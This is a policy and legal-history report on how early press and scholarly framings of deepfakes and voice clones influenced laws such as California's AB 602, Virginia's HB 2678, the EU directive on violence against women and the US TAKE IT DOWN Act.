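# How early warnings about deepfakes and voice clones shaped the laws that followed

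## What framing means, and how the first reports described deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a person or event appears real. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the branch of machine learning behind the technique, and "fake". It began as the username of a Reddit user who started posting fabricated sex videos of famous actresses on the site in late 2017.

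Lawmakers in many countries have since written rules for such material, and these differ a good deal. Some punish people who share fake nudes. Others require labels on video made with AI, forbid misleading footage of a candidate shortly before an election, or let a singer sue over an imitation of her voice. Some of these differences may come from how journalists, campaigners and scholars first described the problem.

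### From face-swaps to image generators

The first deepfakes were face-swaps. Their maker explained his method to the journalist Samantha Cole, who published the first report on them, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (2017). He collected hundreds of pictures of one actress's face from image searches, stock photos and YouTube. His software distorted the pictures, and he trained a neural network to restore the original face from each one. When he then gave the network pictures of a different person, it treated them as distorted pictures of the actress and redrew them with her features.

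The method needed a large stock of photographs and an existing video to paste the face into. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher whom Cole consulted, thought an ordinary graphics card could do the computing in a few hours. In the video of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*, a box sometimes appeared around the face, and the mouth did not quite match the words.

Later tools removed most of this labour. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, turned one full-body photograph into a fake nude in less than a minute, according to Gockel (2024), in *The Current State of Pornographic Deepfakes*. Its developers had trained it only on female bodies, so it worked only on pictures of women. Developers train general image generators in advance on vast collections of pictures, so a user only has to type a request and perhaps add a single photograph.

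In 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, a reporter who worked at Vice in 2017 remembers the Gadot video as shockingly realistic for its time but says it never fooled anyone in the office. He doubts that he could spot some recent fakes on X, formerly Twitter, while scrolling, such as a real photograph of an actress on a red carpet edited to make her dress a little more revealing. Voice cloning has also become easier and now needs only a short sample of speech.

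### The four parts of a framing

The best-known definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, which means more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full framing defines a problem, identifies a cause, passes a moral judgment and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was American news about the cold war, in which journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side. One sentence can do several of these things, and a text may omit some of them.

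What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it emphasises. Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, which matters for any history of legislation.

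Cole's 2017 article illustrates framing, because the people she interviewed described the same videos in two different ways. Grace Evangeline, a porn performer, saw a problem of consent, and said it was wrong to take that away from celebrities by creating fake sex scenes of them. Alia Janine, a retired performer, said the cause was that some men see women only as objects to manipulate. She thought the maker had wronged both the actresses and the performers whose bodies he reused. Neither woman proposed a remedy in the article, but their descriptions suggest punishing whoever makes or shares the videos and taking the videos down.

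Champandard saw deepfakes as a problem of belief, and warned that within months people would be unable to tell forgeries from real footage. He said this was because a single programmer with a recent computer could now do what had once taken a team of visual-effects professionals. His moral judgment was milder than Evangeline's. He called the ethical implications "huge", but thought the episode was in a strange way a good thing because it would force society to adapt. He suggested a loud public debate, software to detect fakes, and better internet policy on both forgery and harassment as remedies.

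Reliably labeling deepfakes as fake would address most of Champandard's worry but none of Evangeline's, because the woman depicted still has not consented, whether or not viewers believe the scene is real. Platforms have tried to address both concerns. Fortune (2023) reported that TikTok had begun to require labels on realistic deepfakes, while also banning deepfakes of private figures and young people. After viewers noticed a deepfake pornography site open in a streamer's browser, the video-streaming site Twitch announced that it would remove even glimpses of such material, including those shown in outrage. Because the pornography site dealt in fakes, viewers did not need protection from deception, so the rule makes sense only as protection for the women depicted, several of whom were Twitch streamers.

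A framing can also become fixed in a single term. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, argued that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood. "Deepfake porn" became such a term. Many campaigners and scholars prefer "image-based sexual abuse", which names the act as abuse. Lawyers and platforms usually write "non-consensual intimate imagery", or NCII, for real or fabricated intimate images made or shared without the depicted person's consent. In this report, "sexual deepfake" means a fabricated nude or sexual depiction of an identifiable person.

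### How the story changed in its first months

Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the opening of the Reddit forum for these videos to 2 November 2017. Cole's report followed on 11 December in Motherboard, the technology outlet of the media company Vice. The headline was about pornography, but Cole also wrote that the world was close to a point where anyone could easily fabricate believable video of "people doing and saying things they never did". She compared the face-swaps to an Adobe tool that could fabricate a person's speech, so synthetic speech was part of the coverage from the start.

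In mid-January 2018, members of the Reddit forums released FakeApp, a program that let people without technical training make face-swaps. Its creator told Motherboard that he eventually wanted to reduce the job to one press of a button. The two descriptions still appeared together at the end of that month. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* (2018) warned of a new kind of revenge porn, in which a former partner could put someone's face on a sex video, and then immediately raised the fear that nothing on the internet could be trusted again.

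Reddit banned the main forum about a month after FakeApp appeared, but the software kept circulating and was soon used for political content. In April 2018 the news site BuzzFeed used FakeApp to fit the mouth of the actor and director Jordan Peele to old footage of Barack Obama, as Resnick (2018) reported in *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories*. BuzzFeed presented the video as a warning. Around the same time the technologist Aviv Ovadya was predicting an "information apocalypse", and Science Friday featured him and Cole in the same radio segment, *The Reality Distorting Tools of the Future*.

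Later in 2018, Cole objected that the media had responded to the face-swaps by discussing possible political hoaxes, when attention belonged with the women the videos had harmed. In VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018), she recalled that the Reddit user's name had become "a symbol of Truth's deterioration". Yet her own first article contained the wider forecast, and she told NPR (2018) that politicians, like celebrities and porn performers, were easy targets because so many images of them exist.

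### What studies of the coverage found

The complaint can be partly checked. *Conjecturing fearful futures* (Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, 2021) gives the fullest account of the early coverage. The researchers searched a news database for English-language stories of at least 500 words that used the term three times or more, and read 387 stories published between January 2018 and July 2019, more than half of them American. Coverage began with the Reddit forum and FakeApp and then, in their words, "swiftly turned to political consequences" with the Obama video. It grew in June 2019, when the US House Intelligence Committee heard expert testimony on deepfakes, and returned to pornography at the end of that month with the release of DeepNude.

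Journalists writing about politics had few incidents to report, so they described imagined ones in detail, such as a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe or of a president ordering a nuclear strike. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call this habit "conjectured specificity". Several newsrooms made their own deepfakes to show the danger, including Australia's ABC, with a false video of Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull, and the *Mail on Sunday*, with one of the actress Emma Thompson promoting Brexit. A doctored clip of Nancy Pelosi, one of the best-known videos of the period, was a cheap fake, which is misleading footage made with ordinary editing. The study supports Cole on the direction of the coverage but is less useful on the proportions, because Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson noted that many stories dealt with pornography and then set those passages aside to concentrate on politics and journalism.

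In *Politics and porn*, Burkell and Gosse (2020) applied discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts construct their subject, to news articles about deepfakes. They found that journalists described four problems: deepfakes were too easy to make and spread, created false beliefs, undermined the political process, and were sexual content made without consent. In Entman's terms, ease of production is closer to a cause than a problem, and it could be a cause of any of the other three.

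Later scholars cite the study as evidence that coverage of politics crowded out coverage of abuse. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, draws on it to argue that news coverage often put misinformation and democracy ahead of sexual abuse. Gockel reports from it that journalists barely ever mentioned the misogyny of the videos. But Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim's *Whose dystopia is it anyway?* (2021) found that global coverage framed deepfakes both as a threat to a shared sense of reality and as a means of abusing and harassing women online. The criticism therefore seems right about emphasis, but too strong if it means that reporters ignored the women entirely.

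The Russia–Ukraine war strengthened the description of deepfakes as a political threat. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (Ahmad, Arif and colleagues, 2026) analysed 308 articles from 19 newspapers in 19 countries. The newspapers named states, technology companies, criminal networks and propagandists as the actors behind deepfakes, and proposed solutions ranging from detection technology and regulation to education. Because all the articles concern the war, political and security threats are likely to feature prominently, and the study cannot show how the same newspapers treated sexual deepfakes. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, an analysis of tweets about deepfakes in the same war, found that news stories and tweets sharing them far outnumbered users' own discussion. It raised the possibility that the coverage was out of proportion to the threat and was itself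 feeding distrust.

Ordinary users do not simply repeat what newspapers emphasise. In *Generating a Deepfake Frame*, Zhou and Qiao mapped discussions on Reddit and found that people talked mostly about the technology, voices, actors and jobs, while consent was a peripheral topic. News coverage may therefore explain only part of why consent became central to the debate late.

### Five framings and two tests

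Five framings have shaped the argument over law, and each has its own problem and its own favoured remedy:

- **Sexual abuse.** Someone makes or shares a sexual image of a real person without consent, and the law should punish that person, remove the image or ban the tool.
- **The end of trust in recordings.** People lose the ability to rely on what they see and hear, a warning that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron put into its most influential legal form, and the usual remedies are detection, labels and proof of origin.
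- **A threat to elections.** A convincing fake of a candidate misleads voters when there is little time to correct it, and lawmakers should restrict or label such material near a vote.
- **A tool of fraud.** A criminal imitates a relative, an employer or an official, often by voice, and the remedy is to stop the call or payment and to punish the impostor.
- **The taking of a face or voice.** A company or user exploits someone's likeness without permission or payment, and the person should have a right to control it.

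Burkell and Gosse's four problems do not include fraud or taking a person's likeness, although coverage of deepfakes had mentioned voices since December 2017.

Three kinds of evidence help show whether one of these framings shaped a law. The first is shared wording, which is the easiest to find and to misread. Several American election statutes refer to "materially deceptive" media, but two legislatures may use the same phrase because one copied the other or because both copied an older law. A documented route from the framing to the law is better evidence. It may include testimony to a committee, a sponsor's stated reasons, a model bill (draft legislation that an advocacy group offers lawmakers to copy) or, in European Union law, a recital (one of the numbered paragraphs that give reasons before the binding articles). The third kind is evidence of other explanations, such as an existing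 statute that needed only a small extension, industry lobbying, or a scandal. When sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread in early 2024, American politicians and the White House called for new legislation. A bill passed after that may owe more to the scandal than to six years of warnings.

A framing's accuracy is separate from its influence, because lawmakers can act on a mistaken warning or ignore a sound one. The evidence on accuracy is whether the predicted harm occurred, whether the remedy fitted it, and whether the rule survived in court, but each of these can mislead. A harm may fail to appear because the warning worked. A remedy may fit the harm as campaigners first described it but not the form it later took. Courts decide whether a rule is lawful, and in the United States the constitutional protection of free speech covers a good deal of false speech. Whether judges there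 uphold a rule therefore doesn't show whether its supporters described the danger accurately.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2017 | Motherboard publishes Cole's report on the Reddit user "deepfakes". |
| Mid-January 2018 | Reddit users release FakeApp. |
| February 2018 | Reddit bans its main deepfakes forum. |
| April 2018 | BuzzFeed publishes the Obama video with Jordan Peele. |
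| 13 June 2019 | The US House Intelligence Committee holds its hearing on deepfakes. |
| Late June 2019 | DeepNude, an app that turns photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, appears. |
| March 2023 | TikTok requires labels on realistic deepfakes. |
| January 2024 | Automated calls in a clone of President Biden's voice urge New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. |
| January 2024 | Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on social media. |
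| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act, which includes disclosure rules for deepfakes, enters into force. |
| 19 May 2025 | President Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing NCII, real or fabricated. |
| Early 2026 | Users of Grok, the chatbot on X, generate sexualised images of women on demand, and France and India announce investigations. |
| 19 May 2026 | The TAKE IT DOWN Act's deadline passes for platforms to set up a system for removing reported images within 48 hours. |

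## Sexual deepfakes: deception or lack of consent

Critics of sexual deepfakes give two accounts of what is wrong with them. On the deception account, viewers believe that the depicted person took part in the scene, and she loses her reputation or job as a result. On the consent account, someone has turned her into a sexual performer without her agreement.

Early supporters of legislation argued from both deception and lack of consent. In the blog post *Got a legislative idea?*, Simon (2019), a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, described people who paste a victim's face into a pornographic video and send it to her employer or family "as if it were real". The American screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA argued from consent. In Variety's *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing 'Deep Fake' Videos* (2019), the union's president, Gabrielle Carteris, said that new technology does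 not change the expectation of consent before anyone depicts a person in sexually explicit material.

Under both accounts, the sender in the case Simon described did something wrong. The accounts lead to different conclusions in less typical cases, and a legislature has to decide those cases when it writes a definition.

### Three test cases

If the maker writes "fake" across the video, the woman has little to complain about on the deception account, but the label makes no difference on the consent account, as Evangeline's complaint already implied. Defamation law has the same limitation as the deception account because it deals with false statements of fact. Douglas Mirell, a lawyer who advised SAG-AFTRA, told Proctor (2019), in *On the Frontier of the 2020 Election Season, California Legislates Deepfakes*, that once someone identifies a video as a deepfake, it is difficult to argue that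 it states a fact about the person. Labels are unreliable because other people can crop them out and repost the video, but on the deception account that still gives the woman no complaint against the labelled version.

A fake so crude that it fools nobody, as the staff at Vice remembered the Gal Gadot video, is still made without consent. But it is also a problem for the consent account. If it does not matter whether viewers believe the image, it is hard to explain why a bad face-swap wrongs someone when a rude cartoon of her, or a short story with her name in it, may not. Simon wrote that the lawyers on his subcommittee worked to keep cartoons and parody out of his bill. A law based on consent needs some such boundary, and legislators usually require that the person is recognisable or that the image looks real. A realism requirement can be justified without relying on deception, because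 a lifelike image displays a person's body to viewers in a way that a cartoon does not, even when they know it is false.

The third case is a fake that never leaves the maker's computer. The deception account gives no grounds for objecting to it. Under the consent account, it is wrong if the wrong lies in making sexual use of someone's likeness at all, but not if it lies in exposing her to others. One objection to the first reading is that a private sexual fantasy also uses someone without permission, and few people would want to punish that. The philosopher Carl Öhman named this puzzle the "pervert's dilemma" in 2020. He answered that one private image, taken alone, may look much like a fantasy, but the practice as a whole overwhelmingly targets women and helps to keep them unequal. A more practical answer is that a file, unlike a fantasy, can leak. In 2025 the British Parliament made it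 an offence in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent.

### The dispute over names

When deepfakes appeared, sharing intimate images without consent was usually called "revenge porn". The term originally described people who posted intimate photographs of a former partner, and it implies that the motive is what makes the act wrong. The law professor Mary Anne Franks, who led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group for victims, objected that many people who share such images have no grudge against the person in them and may want money, or attention from other men online. She and the group preferred the term "nonconsensual pornography" and opposed laws that make prosecutors prove an intent to harass.

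Hinkle (2019) drew the same contrast in writing about Katie Hill, who resigned from the US Congress that year after media outlets published intimate photographs of her. Hill blamed an abusive partner and the right-wing outlets that ran the pictures. Revenge might describe the partner's motive, but hardly an editor's. Hinkle called the publication of such images an act of sexual violence and a violation of "sexual privacy", an idea that Danielle Citron had developed. Citron uses the term to cover people's control over their bodies and over what others learn of their sexual lives. She applied it to deepfakes as well because, although they do not show the victim's real body, they take over her sexual identity and display it to strangers.

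The British law professor Clare McGlynn, writing with Erika Rackley, proposed the term "image-based sexual abuse". They objected to the word "porn" because it suggests entertainment and draws attention to the content of the picture instead of the conduct of the person who made or sent it. Their term is also broader than the alternatives, because it covers taking, making, altering and sharing intimate images without consent, and threatening to share them. It therefore includes a fake that nobody but its maker has seen. More people have used the term "deepfake porn" than have defended it, but it has the advantage that newspaper readers understand it at once.

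NCII is the most neutral of these names, and campaigners use it too. Plataforma Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's organisation, uses it when describing the humiliation, anxiety and post-traumatic stress that survivors often experience. The name does not refer to motive, which makes it convenient for drafting laws, but critics think it also conveys too little about harm.

This vocabulary appeared more readily in politicians' statements than in statutes. On the day California's law was signed, Carteris spoke of "nonconsensual pornography" and of a basic human right to live free from "image-based sexual abuse", according to the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *California Clamps Down on Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*. The law refers to "sexually explicit material". It does not contain the word "deepfake", as Mirell and Geller (2019) pointed out in *Tracking Early State Legislative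 Efforts To Curb Deepfakes*. The elements a victim or prosecutor must prove show which account of the wrong lawmakers adopted.

### California changes its mind

Marc Berman, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 602 on 14 February 2019. The first version made it a misdemeanour to make a "deceptive recording" with the intent to distribute it, knowing that it was likely to deceive viewers or to "defame, slander, or embarrass" its subject. The maximum penalty was a year in county jail and a $2,000 fine. The bill exempted any recording with a disclosure clear enough to stop people from believing it. In his press release, *Berman Introduces Bill to Prevent Spread of Malicious Deepfakes* (2019), Berman said that he had modelled the penalties on the state's revenge porn law. He mentioned the harassment of women, but also violence, elections and national security.

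People familiar with the drafting told Crighton (*Assembly pens bill aimed at face-swapping videos*, 2019) that the bill intentionally focused on sexual material, because men were already using the technology to harass women. Yet a man could have posted a fake sex video of a colleague without committing an offence under the bill if he clearly labelled it as fake. Melanie Howard, an intellectual property lawyer whom Crighton interviewed, knew of no accepted legal standard for embarrassment. She also expected free speech objections under the First Amendment, because the bill punished the mere creation of a recording.

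Berman amended the bill several times over the next four months:

- **28 March.** The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019) lost its criminal penalties and moved to the Civil Code. The maker of a deceptive recording would owe damages if he knew that it defamed its subject.
- **2 May.** The bill now extended the existing right to sue over intimate images to people whom someone had falsely depicted in them, but only if a reasonable person would believe that the altered image was authentic.
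- **28 June.** The California Legislature replaced that text with a new section of the Civil Code, 1708.86, about sexually explicit material made or disclosed without consent.

The new text came from another bill. Senator Connie Leyva had introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 564* (2019) a week after Berman's. SAG-AFTRA was its sponsor, the California term for an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. According to SAG-AFTRA (2019), the bill had won unanimous support before the Senate Appropriations Committee shelved it, and the union said it would pursue other avenues in Sacramento. Berman's bill then took the section number and consent test from Leyva's, along with its clause on disclaimers, word for word. Leyva became a co-author of Berman's bill and SAG-AFTRA became its sponsor. The route from the consent framing to the statute is therefore clearly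 documented.

The union had its own reasons for caring about consent. Its members sign contracts that govern nude scenes, and film-makers could now remove an actor's underwear in post-production or put her head on someone else's body. The enacted definition of consent reads like a rule for film sets. It requires a signed agreement in plain language that describes the sexual material and the work in which it will appear. The performer can withdraw within three business days, unless she had at least 72 hours to review the terms or her agent, manager or lawyer approved the agreement. The definition also protects a student whose classmate fabricates a nude of her, because there is no consent without a signed agreement.

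Feminist scholarship probably contributed too, though the evidence is weaker. In May 2019 SAG-AFTRA held a panel on deepfakes that included Franks, and its magazine described the problem as image-based sexual abuse. The union therefore knew the campaigners and their terms, but they may not have changed its views on performers' consent.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 3 October 2019. As passed, the law lets the depicted person sue anyone who creates and intentionally discloses the material and who knew, or reasonably should have known, that she did not consent. She can also sue someone who only passes it on, but only if she shows that he actually knew she did not consent. She can recover her losses and the defendant's profits, or choose statutory damages, which are set by law and need no proof of loss. These range from $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if he acted with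 malice. Mirell and Geller, who had worked on the bill for the union, noted that the upper limits match those for copyright infringement. The law exempts newsworthy material and protected commentary, but a person's fame alone does not make a sexual image of her newsworthy.

Under AB 602, a notice that the depicted person did not authorise the material or take part in it "shall not be a defense". Proctor reported at the time that the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky had described both of Berman's 2019 deepfake laws as allowing material with a disclaimer. That was true only of AB 730, which concerned election candidates, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) confirmed. Berman's two laws therefore had opposite rules on disclaimers, which makes sense if a political fake wrongs voters by misleading them and a sexual fake wrongs the person in it.

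AB 602 kept a realism requirement, covering only material that "realistically" depicts the person. Leyva's bill had covered any transfer of the material, even to one friend, but the final law refers to distribution "to the public". Her bill had also set a much higher upper limit on statutory damages, at $500,000.

Lawyers at BakerHostetler raised further doubts in JD Supra's *If Signed by Governor, California Bill AB-602 Will Provide Private Right* (2019). A plaintiff may struggle to prove that a defendant knew she had not consented. Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so a victim who cannot find the maker, or finds that he has no money, may recover nothing. California had made consent the test, but the lawyers thought that the law protected only the person whose face appears and gave no claim to the performer whose body the maker reused. The retired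 performer Alia Janine had complained of such reuse in Motherboard's first report.

Deception became relevant again in California law in 2024 with SB 926, which the Los Angeles District Attorney proposed to make distributing fabricated intimate images a crime (California Senate Public Safety Committee, 2024). The Legislature limited the offence to images that a reasonable person would believe to be authentic, and also required serious emotional distress. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has a similar realism test for fabricated images. One possible explanation is that criminal penalties for speech attract closer constitutional scrutiny than civil damages do, so drafters look for limits. A labelled fake could therefore expose its maker to a lawsuit in California but perhaps not to prosecution. AB 621 has since extended the section that AB 602 created to people who help others break it.

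### Virginia adds a sentence

Virginia acted before California and with much less drafting. Simon traced his bill, HB 2678, to a few weeks before the 2019 session, when someone tagged him in a Facebook post linking to a newspaper article about a new form of harassment, used mostly against women. He had introduced the state's revenge porn bill in 2014, so he asked the legislature's attorneys to draft an update covering artificially created images. His account is good evidence that press coverage of abuse influenced a law, even as reporters were turning towards politics. The existing statute was also important because it gave him an offence and a penalty to build on.

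The Virginia General Assembly's *HB2678* (2019) kept the core of the existing offence, which is to "maliciously" disseminate or sell a nude image of another person without authority and with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. The amendment added that "another person" includes someone whose image was used to create or modify a picture, if the maker meant to depict an actual person and that person is recognisable by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The section applies whether or not viewers believe the picture is real. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $2,500 fine.

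The law covers only people with certain motives, as Franks's objection to the term "revenge porn" would predict. It covers a man who sends a fake nude of his former wife to her employer. But a hobbyist who posts face-swaps of actresses for other fans, as the Reddit user "deepfakes" did, can say that he didn't mean to harass anyone. Mirell and Geller thought that malice and intent would be difficult to prove, though they accepted that a criminal law probably needed such elements. The August 2026 version of the Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* still requires both. A 2024 amendment widened the section to cover some obscene images in which the person is not naked.

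Simon's supporting evidence predated deepfakes and concerned genuine images. Morris (2019), in *General Assembly expands revenge porn law to include fake nudes*, cited a 2015 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative in which 51 percent of victims said they had considered suicide and 39 percent said the crime had affected their careers and working lives. A convincing fake seems likely to do comparable damage, but in 2019 there was still little direct evidence of this.

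### The European directive

The European Commission (2022) proposed a directive on violence against women that would oblige member states to create an offence of "non-consensual sharing of intimate or manipulated material". The offence's title reflects only the consent account, but the recital explaining it described sexual deepfakes as material that would falsely appear to others to be authentic or truthful. The recital also referred to resemblance to existing objects, places and events, which is odd wording for a passage about sexual images.

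The wording closely matches the definition of a deepfake in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which set out when users must disclose that content is artificial. The drafters seem to have reused a definition written for labelling in a criminal law about consent. After two years of negotiation, the recital in the final text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) still refers to material that "would falsely appear to other persons to be authentic or truthful".

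Directive 2024/1385 contains the offence in Article 5, which requires member states to punish three kinds of intentional conduct:

1. making images of a person's sexual activities or intimate parts accessible to the public, through information technology and without her consent, where this is likely to cause her serious harm;
2. producing, manipulating or altering material so that she appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without her consent, where this is likely to cause her serious harm;
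3. threatening to do either of these things in order to coerce her.

The article does not make deception an element of the offence. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, and this one says that the offence "should include" deepfakes that look authentic, which does not exclude others. A defence lawyer could still cite it in a case about a clearly labelled video. The provision on fabricated material refers to sexual activities, while the one on intimate parts is written with genuine images in mind. A fake picture of a woman standing naked, which is what a nudifying app typically produces, does not clearly fall under either provision, and this may be the more serious gap.

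The requirements of publicity and serious harm also narrow the offence. According to the recitals, publicity means potentially reaching "a number of persons", and judges can infer likely harm from the circumstances. Member states may adopt stricter rules and have until June 2027 to bring their laws into line.

The two accounts of the wrong lead to different results under the laws and drafts described so far:

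| Text | Fake openly labelled as fake | Crude fake that fools nobody | Fake that the maker never shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 602, first draft | Exempt | Exempt | Criminal only if deceptive and meant for distribution |
| AB 602, as enacted | Covered | Covered only if realistic | Not covered |
| Virginia's HB 2678 | Covered, given malice and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Covered on the same terms, if the person is recognisable | Not covered |
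| Directive 2024/1385, Article 5 | Probably covered, if serious harm is likely | Uncertain | Not covered |

The draft most concerned with deception was the only one that could apply to a fake before anyone other than its maker had seen it. Basing the law on consent instead gave victims a claim even when a fake was labelled as fake, but legislators then defined the wrong as sharing the fake rather than making it.

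The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the proposal's aim but argued in *Only more rights will protect women on the internet* (2023) that it focused on criminalising online conduct and neglected the causes of violence against women, including the way platforms' business models amplify it. Plataforma Mulheres regards the directive as a major step forward but notes that some member states still rely on general privacy or defamation laws. Defamation law is poorly suited to sexual deepfakes, for the reason Mirell gave.

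### Counting deepfakes

Three numbers recur in the debate. The oldest comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam cybersecurity firm that worked on detecting deepfakes. It counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online in July 2019, up from about 8,000 in December 2018, and classified 96 percent of them as non-consensual pornography, leaving about 600 of other kinds. Proctor contrasted that percentage with the public alarm, which was mostly about politics.

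The 96 percent figure covers only videos that Deeptrace could find on the open web. It leaves out audio, private messages and still images, including those made with DeepNude, which had appeared weeks earlier. It also counts videos rather than victims, and a single actress may appear in a great many. Most of the pornographic videos were on sites devoted to deepfakes, where visitors knew they were watching fakes, so the figure, if anything, supports the consent account. But it cannot explain California's choice, because Berman's bill had switched to consent in June, before Deeptrace finished counting.

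In 2023 Home Security Heroes, a consumer website about online security, reported 95,820 deepfake videos, about six and a half times Deeptrace's total. It said that 98 percent were pornographic and that 99 percent of the people in the pornographic videos were women. The Children's Commissioner for England used the same 99 percent figure in 2025 when calling for a ban on nudifying apps. Some of the apparent growth in videos may come from different search methods, because two organisations did the counting. The count was also still limited to videos, at a time when image generators and voice clones were spreading quickly. Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly in early 2024 described a website that claimed to have "undressed" people in 350,000 photographs, and a count of videos leaves out images like these.

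The third number is a forecast that people would share eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure was itself a projection, made that year by DeepMedia, an American company that sells detection tools, which estimated that people would share about that many video and voice deepfakes on social media. To reach eight million in two years, the total would have to double every six months. The British government published the forecast in February 2025, and the European Parliament's research service repeated it that summer. By early 2026 the British government was saying that an estimated eight million deepfakes had been shared in 2025. That total is identical to the forecast, so officials seem to have presented the forecast as an estimate of what had happened, without anyone doing a count.

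Nobody has a reliable total for sexual deepfakes. The 98 percent figure for pornography applies to videos on websites, while the eight million deepfakes shared in 2025 include cloned voices and whatever else people post on social media, so the two figures cannot be combined. The laws in California, Virginia and the EU did not depend on a total, since each protects even a single victim of a single image.

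## From punishing people who share images to banning the tools that make them

The laws that Virginia and California passed in 2019 targeted people who made or shared fakes. Those people may be impossible to find, or may be schoolboys. From 2023, several scandals drew attention to the platforms that hosted the images, and then to the companies whose software made them.

### School cases and the Taylor Swift images

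In October 2023, girls at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, learned that boys had used AI tools to turn ordinary photographs of them into nudes. Two of the girls, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, both 14, began campaigning for a federal law. In February 2024, students at a Beverly Hills middle school circulated fake nudes of 16 eighth-graders, and the school expelled five students. *AB 621* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a bill on nudifying apps, cites this case. It also cites a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, in which 40 percent of students knew of deepfakes being shared at school, a minority of them sexual.

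The school cases made it harder to blame only the person who made the image, because the boys were children themselves and the apps had done nearly all the work of making the pictures. Berry's family also had a complaint against Snapchat, which left her pictures up for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

The sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024 drew attention to both platforms and toolmakers. One post on X received about 47 million views in the roughly 17 hours before the company suspended the account. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator. Yet the first bill senators introduced in response, the DEFIANCE Act, would have let victims sue the individuals who made or shared such images.

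### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Berry and Mani campaigned for it, as did Melania Trump after her husband returned to office. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images and requires platforms to remove them on request.

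The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone has created or altered with software, AI or other technical means, and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. An image is intimate if it shows uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or shows sexual acts or sexual fluids on the body.

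The phrase "viewed as a whole" matters when the maker of a fake labels it as one. If the word "fake" runs across the picture, a defendant can argue that nobody could mistake it for an authentic photograph. It is less clear whether a caption beside the picture would have the same effect. The definition also excludes the crude face-swaps of 2017. Congress therefore made deception part of the definition, although most of the offence concerns consent.

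When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery online and that:

1. she did not consent to publication;
2. she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
3. it is not a matter of public concern;
4. the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

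Because actual harm can replace intent, the offence can cover the hobbyist whom Virginia's law misses if his fake causes psychological harm to the woman in it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish. It does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it, or a company that only supplies the software.

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, but not to email or internet access providers. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, must send a signed notice with the image's location, a statement of good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and can seek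 civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. The Act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores a notice.

The criminal offence took effect as soon as Trump signed the Act. In April 2026 a man in Ohio pleaded guilty to charges that included publishing digital forgeries, in the first conviction under the Act. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which began on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the flood of Grok images on X.

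### Objections to the removal duty

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the removal duty covers more than the crime does. The removal provision does not repeat the exceptions for matters of public concern and for images that someone voluntarily exposed in public. It also has no penalty for false notices, whereas American copyright law lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes a false infringement claim. The EFF expected that small platforms, with 48 hours to act and facing a large fine, would remove material without checking it or rely on error-prone automated filters. The CDT made similar criticisms, and both groups warned that the Act does not clearly exempt encrypted services, whose operators cannot see what their users send.

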